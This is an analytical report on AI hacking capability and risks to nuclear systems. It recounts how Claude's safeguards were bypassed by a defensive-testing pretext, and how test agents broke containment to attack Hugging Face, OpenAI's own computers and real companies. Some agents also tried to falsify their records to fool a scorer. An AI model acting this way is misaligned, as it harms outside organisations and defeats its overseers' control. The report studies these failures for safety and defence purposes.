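An organization that installs security updates closes the holes that software makers know about. An intruder may then need a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it. Zero-days used to take skilled people weeks or months to find, and governments paid large sums for good ones.

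Anthropic reported in April 2026 that its model Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic also measured how often its models could turn a flaw into a working exploit, a program that takes advantage of it. With a set of flaws in the Firefox browser, Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times, though against a test version that lacked some of the browser's outer protections.

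Well over 90% of the zero-days still had no fix when Anthropic made its announcement, so the company described only a few of them. This left room for doubt, and in June Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) collected the public evidence. Some skeptics had pointed out that GPT-5.5 was about as good as Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks. This suggests that Mythos Preview was not unique, but it should not reassure defenders, who would have two such models to worry about.

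OpenAI's safety rules include a "Critical" level for hacking ability. A model reaches it if it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human intervention, or if it can devise and carry out new attack strategies against hardened targets, given only a high-level goal. Before the release of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached this level, and AISI considers that its Zero Energy result supports the rating. The result fits the second criterion much better than the first, because Zero Energy was a single simulated network and the first criterion requires many real-world systems.

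When Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra, the model consistently exploited high-impact flaws across a range of targets but had no successful attacks on "fully hardened" ones. This probably doesn't contradict AISI's findings, because "hardened" has no standard meaning and the two groups attacked different things. Claims about "hardened" targets are hard to interpret without knowing which defenses the testers had switched on.

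### People who attack with agents

Criminals and spies have been using AI tools against real organizations for more than a year. In November 2025 Anthropic described an espionage campaign that it attributed to a group working for the Chinese state. The group used Claude to attack about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a few. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation.

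The attackers got around Claude's safeguards partly by telling it that it was doing defensive testing for a security firm. Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the attackers had to check its output. The campaign relied mostly on ordinary hacking tools that anyone can obtain. With Claude, a few spies could run operations that would otherwise have needed a team.

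A year later the NCSC found much the same pattern on a larger scale. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks across several sectors since September. Attackers were adapting agent software that security firms had built to test their clients' defenses, and running it on cheap models that anyone can download or on models they accessed through illegal resellers. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but they exploited no new weaknesses, and the tools gave a typical attacker nothing that wasn't already available to him.

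One week later, the NCSC responded to the Zero Energy result with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). This is consistent with the agency's earlier judgment, which was about what attackers are doing rather than what the best models can do. Most attackers have no reason to use a zero-day on a victim who has left a known vulnerability unpatched for months. A government trying to break into another government's military network has more reason to use one, and would be very unlikely to disclose that it had succeeded.

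Safeguards limit what most people can do with the best models. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick its models into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also monitors accounts, so someone who keeps trying until a request gets through risks losing access. These measures would not restrain a state that builds its own models or steals somebody else's, and anyone can remove the safeguards from a model whose weights are public.

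### Whether defenders gain as much

System owners can use the same ability that helps intruders find flaws to find and fix them. In AISI's case study of a shared computing system, a model discovered that an ordinary user could reach other users' data by combining five steps. Finding this route cost less than £150, and the engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

Software makers are doing this on a large scale. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said in November 2026 that major suppliers were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. The Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, had received more than a thousand fixes in a month. Martin reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that exploit such flaws. Horne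 still warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents, because flaws that organizations had long tolerated were becoming so easy to find.

Defenders have some advantages. They can give a model their own source code and network plans, which an intruder must steal or work without. A fix by one supplier protects every customer who installs it.

AI shortens the time it takes to find a flaw and write the fix, but the owner still has to test the fix and take systems out of service to install it. Until that is done, the network is exposed to any attacker who finds the flaw independently. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, thinks attackers will gain more from AI for now because they can use it more freely than defenders can. He cites the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attack is a technical problem while defense is a political one (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers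 much more than defenders*). An attacker can tolerate an agent that crashes a few of the victim's machines, but the victim's own security team needs permission before it runs an agent on the payroll system.

Fixes are likely to arrive especially slowly in nuclear command, because operators have to certify equipment before they use it. They also have to think hard about letting an AI respond to intrusions by itself, because it might mistake routine maintenance for an attack and disconnect a radar.

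On the other hand, a military can have models and human experts search its own code for months, and it can run critical functions on simple equipment with few flaws to find. So even if attackers have the advantage across the economy, they may not have it against nuclear systems. That depends on what each government has done to protect its systems, which outsiders mostly cannot see.

### From a test network to a military one

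None of these tests used a military network. The closest nuclear match to Zero Energy is the office network of a weapons laboratory, which also holds secret research on ordinary computers. AISI noted that most companies now rely on cloud services, so few keep their whole network on their own premises. This makes the test less realistic for a company but probably more realistic for a weapons laboratory. If such a laboratory had defenses like Zero Energy's and nobody read the alerts, it would be sensible to assume, as of December 2026, that an agent with a foothold could take over the network and copy its files for a few hundred dollars.

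A laboratory with a competent security team would be harder to break into. An agent would need to stay hidden there for hours, which makes Irregular's evasion scores relevant. For illustration, an intruder with a 52% chance of getting past each of five independent checks would get past all five about 4% of the time. Real checks would be neither independent nor equally hard, and an attacker that already had the files might not mind being discovered. But staying hidden is the part of the job at which agents have shown the least progress.

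NC3 is even further from anything in the tests. Every range gave the agent a network connection to its target, while the most sensitive nuclear systems are supposed to have an air gap, meaning no connection to outside networks. Much of the equipment is old or purpose-built, and its manuals are unlikely to be in any model's training data. The agents in Booz Allen's laboratory coped with unfamiliar systems, which suggests that unfamiliar equipment is more likely to slow an agent down than to stop it. But those agents could experiment, and an intruder who experimented on a missile warning system would probably be noticed by the people who monitor it.

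Administrative control of the computers at a nuclear command post would also achieve less than it did in the Zero Energy test, where gaining it was the goal and ended the run. Someone with that control could perhaps read messages or shut down displays, but would still have to get past codes and crews to cause a launch.

These are reasons to think that the task is harder, but nobody has published a measurement of how much harder. The past year's results are a reason not to rely on a large margin. In April 2026 the best model beat a weak network in 3 of 10 attempts, and by December a rival company's models were beating a hardened one every time. AISI said in April that it would build ranges with active monitoring and real-time response to attacks. Zero Energy had only automated monitoring and no real-time response, so a result from a range with both would be better evidence about military networks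 than any of the scores so far.

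## Whether AI agents attack systems without being told to

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers, without being told to. OpenAI had given each agent a hacking exercise with one practice target, and Hugging Face was not part of the exercise. In AISI's tests of hacking skill, the testers chose the target. The July attack and several smaller incidents are the best public evidence on whether agents will choose their own.

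### The attack on Hugging Face

The main outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and behavior. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 records of agents' runs, including the reasoning the models wrote out before acting, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent each other.

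In the exercise, ExploitGym, an agent is given a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to capture a flag. Some tasks are unintentionally impossible because the flaw gives no way to reach the flag. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. From July 7, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on the exercise, some with budgets large enough for several days of work. It had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking to measure the models' full ability. It meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other, but they all installed software through the same internal service.

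On July 8, one agent concluded that its task was impossible. It had noticed that agents could see traces of each other's activity in the shared service, so it left a request for help there. Others replied, and 53 agents posted more than a thousand messages within three hours. They soon worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without solving it. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and inferred that an automatic scorer would read their records and fail them for cheating. Hundreds of agents spent the next few days trying to get around this check, but OpenAI was not running one, so they could have submitted the flag and passed.

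The agents turned to Hugging Face because they thought data there might show how the scorer worked. On July 10 an agent found working credentials for Hugging Face accounts left exposed on the internet, and shared them. Early the next morning the same agent got one of the company's servers to reveal private data, and hundreds of others stopped their own work to join in. By that afternoon an agent was running its own commands inside Hugging Face. OpenAI reports that the agents gained administrator-level access across several groups of servers less than 13 hours later. They also copied four private collections of source code. Many of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at the same moment early on July 12, and METR does not know why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on July 13.

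About 1,200 agents, a small minority of those OpenAI had started, used the message board. But of the 533 that were already active on it some hours before the attack, more than 90% took part.

METR examined the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in finding solutions or records of other agents' runs. Understanding the scorer seemed to be the main motive for around 60%, and finding solutions or records for around 30%. These figures are rough because the investigators had far too much material to read themselves and left most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5% of the agents involved had run on the same model, and METR could not rule out that it had misled the investigators. The rest ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents.

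The agents often recognized that they were going beyond their instructions. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one wrote. Another reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back. One judged the attack malicious and stayed out of it. Another avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines, though it kept using stolen credentials. A third vetoed a plan to email a real researcher for access to data because it considered the email a form of manipulation. METR found that between three and six agents thought about alerting a human, but it found none that tried.

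### The intrusion into OpenAI's own computers

On July 19, agents broke into OpenAI's own research computers. METR did not investigate this intrusion, so the public account is the company's.

In one run, agents took full control of a machine running the software that was supposed to contain them. In another, agents based on a different internal model used keys and code that earlier agents had left in storage to regain administrator access. Agents then read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, and set up connections that may have exposed part of the test infrastructure to the internet.

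An agent then solved the exercise in the intended way and captured its flag. One would expect this if the agents were seeking control of OpenAI's computers in order to pass the exercise, but nobody can tell what they would have done next. OpenAI began to stop the runs three minutes after the flag was captured, about five and a half hours after its first alert that day.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) points out that the company had earlier chances to act. Agents had been leaving messages for each other since May. On June 27, staff traced suspicious activity to the same exercise, and those on call advised there was no need to stop it. On July 4, the agents' traffic knocked out the shared software service, and OpenAI discovered that they had gained administrator control of it. The company rebuilt the service, blocked the route they had used and resumed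 the tests three days later.

### Claude on the real internet

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) describes three cases in which Claude entered real organizations' systems. In September, Anthropic added a fourth case and published a much more detailed assessment. A search of about 481 million records, which covered many other kinds of tests and training, found nothing else as serious.

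The same outside company built all four exercises. Claude was given a fictional target and told that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake meant that it did have access. None of the instructions specified which systems Claude was allowed to attack.

- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public library from which most Python programmers install software. Fifteen outside systems installed it. One of them leaked credentials, which Claude used to enter a security company's live database.
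- An internal research model checked whether the internet it could reach was real, decided that it was a replica, and broke into outsiders' accounts. It stopped when it realized its mistake.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of the fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abandon its task.

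Each run involved a single copy of Claude, and Anthropic found no attempt to conceal anything. The company has agreed to let METR investigate all four cases independently.

Meta and Google have also confirmed similar break-ins by their models during tests (CNN, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, August 2026; The Indian Express, *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, September 2026).

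In early August, AISI told OpenAI that models from OpenAI and another company had gone beyond the scope of a routine test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a case in which AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and the model took a series of unauthorized actions online.

### Bad tests, recklessness or hostility

One explanation for these incidents is that the tests were faulty. Another is that the agents were reckless and pursued their assigned task without enough regard for the harm they might do. The most alarming is that the agents were hostile and wanted to do harm or escape human control.

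Faulty tests explain much of what happened. Claude would not have reached any real company if the connection had been off, as intended, and OpenAI's impossible tasks gave its agents a reason to look elsewhere. Of the tasks that came up on the message board, 93% were among the 198 that no model had ever solved. But the faulty tests explain how the agents got out better than they explain what the agents did afterward. OpenAI's agents knew that Hugging Face was a real company outside their task and attacked it anyway. Recklessness fits that case best, and it also fits the July 19 intrusion, though the evidence there is weaker.

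The Claude cases are harder to judge. In July Anthropic considered them closer to operational failures, because Claude kept describing the internet as a simulation. By September Anthropic had changed its mind, concluding that it had relied too much on what Claude said it believed.

Its researchers took the evidence that Mythos 5 had seen during the incident and showed it piece by piece to fresh copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems, while the model had clearly recognized only about 1% as real during the incident. The researchers also replayed the moment before the model committed to uploading the package, with stronger signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged that its target might be real in 88% of these replays, up from 11%, yet it went on acting outside the test about as often as before. It gave up its original route only when the replay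 included an explicit statement that it was dealing with a live computer on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of replays.

So Mythos 5's mistaken belief does not excuse it, because anything short of explicitly correcting that belief changed its behavior little. Recklessness is again the best explanation. A faulty test explains more of the Opus 4.7 case than of the Mythos 5 case. Opus 4.7 knew the company was real but thought it was part of the exercise, and it attacked much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack. It was still careless not to check. The internal research model made what seems to be an honest mistake and stopped, but it continued in most replays, so it may have stopped by chance. Anthropic has not yet studied the Opus 4.6 case in the same depth. In the Meta and Google cases, the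 fact that a break-in happened during a test does not by itself favor recklessness or a faulty test as the explanation.

None of the evidence points to hostility, though the behavior of OpenAI's agents as a group comes closest. Some risked their own chances of passing to gather information for the others. At least 20% showed an interest in falsifying the records of their actions, and about 7% succeeded in small trials. Some gave innocent-sounding labels to malicious changes to Hugging Face's files. In a sense the agents conspired, but their purpose was to pass a test. METR found that they wanted to falsify their records to deceive the automatic scorer, and it found only rare, weak signs that they reasoned about how to hide from people.

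These agents overreached, meaning that they exceeded the limits of a task in order to complete it. In an uprising, an AI would act against people for a purpose of its own and would presumably continue after the task was done. The line between overreach and an uprising is less certain than the terms suggest, because investigators rely heavily on what models write, and models may not write down everything that influences their actions. Mythos 5's answers included an admission of possible harm 27% of the time when researchers told it that the answer was private, compared with 13% otherwise. METR's agreement with OpenAI also did not cover whether the agents would have done something much worse in other circumstances.

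### If the network were nuclear

No company has reported that an agent entered a nuclear command system or a weapons laboratory, or that one aimed to cause mass harm, but the record is incomplete. OpenAI mentions various failed attacks without listing all their targets, and METR's inquiry did not cover whether the agents used the message board to attack anyone besides Hugging Face.

An agent could enter a nuclear site's network without intending to start a war. In July the agents went wherever they thought they might find something useful. They took over a computer that a customer was renting from Modal, a cloud company, largely because it gave them a more convenient internet connection. An agent might target a weapons laboratory's server for the same reason, or to get scientific data or computing power, even if its task had nothing to do with weapons.

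An overreaching agent has much less reason to attack a launch system, since a forged launch order would not help it pass an exam or complete a spreadsheet. One agent that had coordinated much of the work on the message board hoped Hugging Face's computers were connected to the exercise. When others found no connection, it seemed to lose interest, though its record ends soon afterward. A hostile agent would have a reason to continue from a laboratory's office network toward the weapons themselves. Overreach therefore makes theft and disruption more likely but adds little to the risk of a forged order or a nuclear explosion.

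Agents can disrupt a system without intending to, as when they knocked out an OpenAI software service on July 4 that they themselves depended on. If agents cut off a radar feed in the same way, the officers on duty would have to work out who was responsible. That took days after the break-in at Hugging Face, which the company announced on July 16. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to find out whether its own data was affected, and only on July 20 found evidence that its agents might have been the attackers. A government that discovered an intruder in its warning network during a crisis might blame a rival state much sooner than that.

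It is also unclear whether an agent would recognize a nuclear network and stop. When Anthropic's researchers reminded Mythos 5 to stay within its task just before a harmful step, it stopped 90% of the time, but only 40% when the reminder came three steps earlier. A warning on a login page might therefore work at first and then lose its effect as the agent continued. An agent used to realistic exercises might also mistake the network for another simulation.

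In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time, and only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. The figures may therefore not carry over to real systems.

### Whether hacking tests are a fair warning

There is good reason to doubt that these incidents are a warning about nuclear weapons, because every break-in happened during a hacking test in which people had told the agents to attack something and removed the usual safeguards. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* includes the objection that neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's hacks would have happened without prompting. In *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, written for the security company Sophos, McKerchar describes the Hugging Face breach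 as "more of a containment story than an attacker story".

OpenAI calls the attack an "outlier scenario", which required impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents at the same time. It found that the instructions and software it uses in its products can make agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise outside systems in the same exercise.

But OpenAI also found similar behavior in training tasks unrelated to hacking. In May, an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet but could not open the online files it needed. It tried and failed to break through the shared software service to reach the internet. Another agent had to make a post on a practice social media site show a particular time. The site had no setting for this, so the agent gave itself full control of the computer and changed the time, and training rewarded it for succeeding. OpenAI found that such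 probing became more common during part of the training of the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

Missing files and broken tools are also common in ordinary work, so agents will often get tasks they cannot complete as instructed. A hundredfold reduction helps a great deal, but if agents would otherwise attack an outside system in half of all runs, they would still do so in one of every 200. The reduction also lasts only if whoever runs the agent keeps the protections in place.

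The incidents are much weaker evidence about how often this would happen. Anthropic found three cases in its first search, involving six of about 141,000 runs. Many of the other runs may have had no working internet connection, so the rate among agents that could reach the internet may be far higher, but nobody has published that rate.

McKerchar is probably right that containment decided the outcome, but that is reassuring only if the containment around nuclear networks is better than OpenAI's was. OpenAI had also tried to cut its agents off from the internet, but they got out through a service it had provided for installing software without a direct connection. People who run isolated military networks have to bring in software from outside too.

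## Past breaches of nuclear facilities and isolated networks

Hackers were breaking into the computers of nuclear organizations long before AI agents existed. In almost every case that has become public, they got into an office network and went no further. The main exception is Stuxnet, malicious software that attacked the machinery of Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz even though the plant's control systems were isolated from outside networks.

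### Stuxnet at Natanz

An enrichment plant such as Natanz spins uranium gas in centrifuges to concentrate the kind of uranium that sustains a chain reaction. The product can fuel a power station or, after much more enrichment, a bomb. Natanz held no weapons, but a state needs a plant like it to make uranium bombs.

*To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) reconstructs the Stuxnet attack from the software's code and from footage of the plant on Iranian television. Langner, a specialist in industrial control systems, found two versions of the software. The 2007 version raised the gas pressure inside the centrifuges while the operators' screens kept showing normal readings. The 2009 version changed the speed of the rotors. Langner believes the attackers could have destroyed hundreds of centrifuges at once but chose to wear them out gradually so that the failures would look like poor engineering.

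How much damage Stuxnet did is still uncertain. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* cites officials close to the UN's nuclear inspectors, who said that as many as 10% of Iran's centrifuges broke each year anyway. At that rate, a plant running 4,000 of them would lose about 400 a year without any sabotage. The operators also replaced broken machines quickly, and output of enriched uranium rose in the winter of 2009–10. Langner estimates that Stuxnet set the Iranian program back by two years. But he warns that nobody has published how many controllers it infected, and that the problems inspectors recorded in 2009 could have had another cause.

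Most analysts hold the United States and Israel responsible for Stuxnet. Neither government has admitted it, although senior American officials described the operation to a New York Times reporter.

### American weapons sites

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) oversees the American warhead laboratories and plants. Hackers have broken into its networks at least twice since 2020, both times through ordinary commercial software.

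In 2020, hackers hid malicious code in an update from SolarWinds, a company that sells network management software. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) was among the many customers that received it. Heeley says in the podcast episode *Can You Hack a Nuke?* that the hackers spent months stealing information before anyone noticed. Fortune (2020) cited a person familiar with the matter as saying that the hack affected unclassified systems. The US government later blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service.

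In July 2025, hackers exploited flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software. The attack began affecting the Energy Department, including its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), on July 18 and reached only a small number of systems, according to the department's press secretary, quoted in Cyber Daily. He told ProPublica that the department knew of no sensitive or classified information that was compromised. Exchange Monitor reported that Microsoft found three Chinese groups exploiting the flaws as early as July 7. Microsoft did not issue its fixes until July 19, so installing updates promptly would not have kept the intruders out.

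CSO Online, a trade publication, then published a more alarming report that hackers had breached the Kansas City National Security Campus, which makes roughly 80% of the non-nuclear parts in American nuclear weapons. Slashdot's *Foreign Hackers Breached a US Nuclear Weapons Plant Via SharePoint Flaws* quotes the report at length. An unnamed source told CSO Online that federal responders, including some from the National Security Agency, were at the plant by early August. The intruders reportedly entered only office systems. According to Eberly, in *U.S. Nuclear Supply Chain Exposed in Cyberattack on Key Facility*, the production machinery is probably air-gapped, and there is no evidence that anyone stole classified data.

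Eberly also writes that the plant confirmed the attack on July 22, but that statement came from the NNSA and was about the agency as a whole. The Kansas City breach may be part of the July incident, so the two reports should not count as independent evidence. It is also unclear who was responsible, since Microsoft's findings point to Chinese state groups and CSO Online's source blamed Russian criminals.

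Hackers also broke into the cloud computing system of the Air Force, which operates the land-based missiles and the bombers. The breach happened early in 2026, according to *Hackers got into the Air Force cloud computing system*, an Associated Press story that KSL published that November. One unnamed person called the breach a minor nuisance that affected no classified or mission-critical systems, but outsiders can't check this.

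### Civil nuclear plants

Hackers have also breached civil nuclear companies. In 2014, they stole reactor designs and staff data from Korea Hydro and Nuclear Power, which runs South Korea's reactors, and published some of it online. In 2017, they entered the business network of the Wolf Creek plant in Kansas. In 2019, India's nuclear power company admitted that malware had infected a computer on the administrative network at its Kudankulam plant. All three companies said their reactor controls were unaffected.

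| Target | What the intruders entered | What they reportedly did not enter | Who is held responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natanz enrichment plant, Iran, 2007–10 | Controllers for centrifuge valves and motors | No weapons on site | United States and Israel; neither admits it |
| Korea Hydro and Nuclear Power, 2014 | Office computers | Reactor controls | North Korea, according to South Korean investigators |
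| Wolf Creek, United States, 2017 | Business network | Reactor controls | Russian intelligence officers, according to a US indictment |
| Kudankulam, India, 2019 | Administrative network | Reactor controls | A North Korean group, according to private researchers |
| NNSA, 2020 (SolarWinds) | Unclassified systems | Classified systems | Russian foreign intelligence, according to the US government |
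| NNSA, 2025 (SharePoint) | A small number of systems | Classified information, as far as the department knew | Chinese groups used the flaws, according to Microsoft |
| Kansas City plant, 2025 | Office systems | Production machinery | Chinese state groups or Russian criminals |

### Why most intrusions stopped at the office

Six of the seven intrusions in the table stayed in office networks, as far as anyone has disclosed. Office computers are easier to reach because they exchange email with strangers, browse the web and run the same software as millions of other machines. An intruder who wants to move a valve still has to get from the office network into the operational technology network, and the two may not be connected.

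However, one in seven can't be read as a success rate, because nobody knows how many of the other intruders tried to go further, and any who only wanted documents had no reason to tamper with equipment such as pumps. Most of the assurances that control systems were safe also come from the victims or from unnamed officials, sometimes within days of the breach being discovered.

The record also omits breaches that nobody has found. An unknown person uploaded the 2007 version of Stuxnet to a virus-scanning website that same year, but the antivirus industry took six years to recognize it as malicious. Analysts recognized it then only because they had studied the 2009 version, which was much easier to spot. If the attackers had stopped at the first version, Stuxnet might still be undiscovered.

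Intruders do reach operational technology when nothing separates it from the internet. In the summer of 2026, dozens of American water utilities in at least 12 states reported intrusions aimed at their controllers, allegedly by Iranian hackers (Greig, 2026, *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*). The effects were small, such as changes in water pressure and precautionary advice to boil water (Sabin, 2026, *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack*). Sabin also cites a Telegraph report that Iranian-backed hackers caused a four-day shutdown at a British power plant. The type of plant is not publicly known, so this should not be counted as a nuclear incident.

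Once inside such a network, an intruder often finds old software. In Goldstein's *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI*, the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks says that power plants often go years without updates because changing one system might stop it working with others or set off a chain of failures. This poor maintenance makes the barrier around the network more important.

### How intruders cross an air gap

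An air gap blocks network traffic, but people still have to work on the systems behind it, and an attacker can use any of their visits. Engineers bring in software updates and new settings, repair crews plug in laptops to find faults, and someone carries data out for analysis.

Stuxnet probably entered Natanz on the laptops and USB sticks of contractors who were authorized to enter and did not know they were carrying it. The plant had much better security than the small engineering firms that served it, so the attackers infected the firms. Langner argues that almost every industrial or military site with industrial control systems depends on such contractors, many of whom are excellent engineers but "lousy at cyber security".

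The same contractors also carried Stuxnet out, according to Langner, when they took their infected laptops to other clients, such as cement plants, whose networks then passed it on. It eventually infected about 100,000 computers around the world. Langner rejects the popular story that a programming error released it onto the internet.

Military networks have the same weakness. In 2008 someone plugged an infected flash drive into a laptop at a base in the Middle East, and a foreign intelligence agency's software spread to classified US military networks. William Lynn, then the US deputy defense secretary, disclosed the breach in 2010. Page Stoutland, a consultant at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, told Heeley that people in the American defense community have a poor record of "plugging in things they shouldn't plug in".

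Attackers can also get in through a supplier, without visiting the site. The NNSA received the SolarWinds code in a routine update from a trusted supplier. Staff who carry updates into an isolated network on a disc could bring in the same code, and scanning the disc for known viruses would not help if the code was new. Dragos, an industrial security company, advises British civil nuclear operators to share threat intelligence, partly so that they can audit more of their suppliers.

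Some networks recorded as air-gapped are actually connected to the outside. Brian Proctor, who runs a company that tests industrial systems, told Greig that most owners of internet-exposed controllers do not know the devices are exposed, because an outside vendor set up the connection. A technician may have added it for remote maintenance without telling whoever kept the network plan.

Insiders are also a problem, whether they are bribed or act on their own. *UK's nuclear plants face risks of AI-powered cyber-attacks and insider threats* (Pashby, 2026) reports that Britain's National Risk Register for 2026 lists both insiders and AI-enhanced attacks among the threats to civil nuclear plants.

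An air gap still helps, because it takes away most of an attacker's control. Stuxnet could report back only from infected computers with some route to the internet, and in August 2010 Iran's telecommunications provider blocked those reports too. From then on the attackers could not adjust the software, which kept running on the instructions they had written beforehand. They had never had a way to switch it off on controllers it had infected.

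### Which of Stuxnet's costs AI agents lower

Langner judges that Stuxnet's makers needed a state's resources to learn about the plant, get the software in and, above all, test it. He says more than half of the development cost probably went into hiding the attack. AI agents help much more with some of this work than with the rest.

The attackers had to know which controllers Natanz used and how they were wired to the valves and sensors. Langner suggests that whoever supplied this intelligence knew the plant in great detail.

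Part of this knowledge is general, and AI has made that part much easier to acquire. One security specialist told Sabin that attackers once had to obtain a controller or work through its technical manuals before they could attack it. In August 2026, five U.S. agencies (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA) warned that hackers were using AI-generated tools against Siemens controllers in the United States. The agencies said AI greatly reduces the expertise and time needed to write such tools. TechCentral.ie lists the S7-300 and S7-400 series, which Stuxnet also attacked, among the targets. Greig notes that the defense industry uses Siemens controllers heavily. The agencies thought the hackers were mostly still exploring and preparing.

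The same model of controller might run a pump in a brewery or a furnace in a warhead factory, so knowing the controller isn't enough to know the plant. Iran also kept changing the layout of its centrifuges, and any of several changes would have made the 2007 attack useless. No manual explains how a particular plant is set up, so an agent would have to steal that information or piece it together from public sources. Iran was surprisingly careless with it. Iranian television broadcasts showed control-room screens from which Langner could read the arrangement of the centrifuges, and an agent could search far more footage than he did.

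A break-in at an office network could therefore be the first stage of an attack on machinery. Office computers often hold engineering drawings, supplier contracts and maintenance schedules, and AISI's tests suggest that agents can now take over some office networks cheaply.

Agents with a live connection may need less preparation than Stuxnet's makers did. In the Booz Allen tests that Townsend describes, the agents figured out how unfamiliar industrial systems worked as they went along. But they could do this only because they saw the result of each action, which an air gap would prevent.

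Agents make it cheaper to get malicious software into a facility by breaking into a contractor or software supplier. The 2009 version of Stuxnet relied on several zero-days to spread between Windows computers, and agents can now find such flaws for far less than they used to cost. One agent, Claude Mythos 5, has already attacked a supply chain without being told to. This kind of attack needs a person to carry the code across the air gap, but an engineer can do that unknowingly during a normal day's work.

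An agent could do less once its software had crossed into an isolated network. Agents work in a loop of acting and reading the results, and the loop fails when results cannot come back. An agent outside Natanz would have been in the same position as Stuxnet's makers after August 2010, waiting for news of a program it could no longer change. It would have had to plan for everything in advance and write ordinary software, so its ability to adapt would have been of little use once that software was inside.

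In principle, an attacker could send a language model in with the software. The best models need far more computing power than an engineer's laptop has, and a large file that kept a plant's computers busy would be easy to notice. Smaller models would fit more easily but are less capable. This obstacle disappears if the owner installs a capable agent on the isolated network to help its staff.

AI helps least with rehearsing the attack. Langner concludes that the attackers must have tested Stuxnet on working centrifuges with real uranium gas inside, because the same manipulations have completely different effects on empty machines. An agent could replace some of these tests with a simulation, but it would need accurate measurements of how the equipment behaves under stress, which few people have.

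*Porting a PLC Exploit With AI Takes Hours and Hundreds of Dollars* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a recent experiment on a much smaller scale. Researchers at the security company Forescout used Claude to adapt an attack on one industrial controller to another model by the same manufacturer. The work took hours and cost only hundreds of dollars, but it ended with the device permanently out of order. Researchers can buy another controller, but in a weapons plant the failure would alert the operators, and the attacker might not get a second chance.

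Rehearsal matters less to an attacker who only wants to stop production, since a broken controller may do that well enough.

An attacker who does not care about being discovered can save most of what Stuxnet's makers spent on disguise. Langner expected imitators to attack ordinary power stations and factories openly and in large numbers, because those sites use similar equipment and one attack can work on many of them. Weapons plants are few and have unusual processes, so an attacker could not spread the cost of an attack across many targets.

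Agents may make convincing disguises easier to write. The August 2026 warning describes AI-generated tools that pose as legitimate monitoring software. But hiding inside a plant for months also requires predicting what its engineers will check. Agents have scored modestly in tests of evasion, so there is little reason to think they are good at this yet.

AI agents have made much of the preparation for an attack like Stuxnet easier, but the physical testing is almost as hard as before. Many more groups could now attempt crude sabotage at a site that makes nuclear weapons. Precise and lasting sabotage of an isolated plant probably still requires a state.

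### Stolen designs and damaged production lines

None of the intrusions in the table gave anyone the power to use a nuclear weapon. An intruder who copied every file at the Kansas City plant would have no launch codes and no way to send an order to a missile crew.

The theft could still do serious harm. Eberly notes that even unclassified specifications can help an adversary judge how reliable and precise American weapons are, or find weak points in their supply chain. A state trying to build a bomb might save years with a stolen warhead design if it already had plutonium or enriched uranium. A criminal gang would gain much less from the same files unless it sold them.

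Sabotaging production takes effect slowly. If an attack stopped the Kansas City plant for six months, new parts would arrive late and the United States would fall behind on maintaining and replacing its warheads, but it would still have the thousands of weapons already built.

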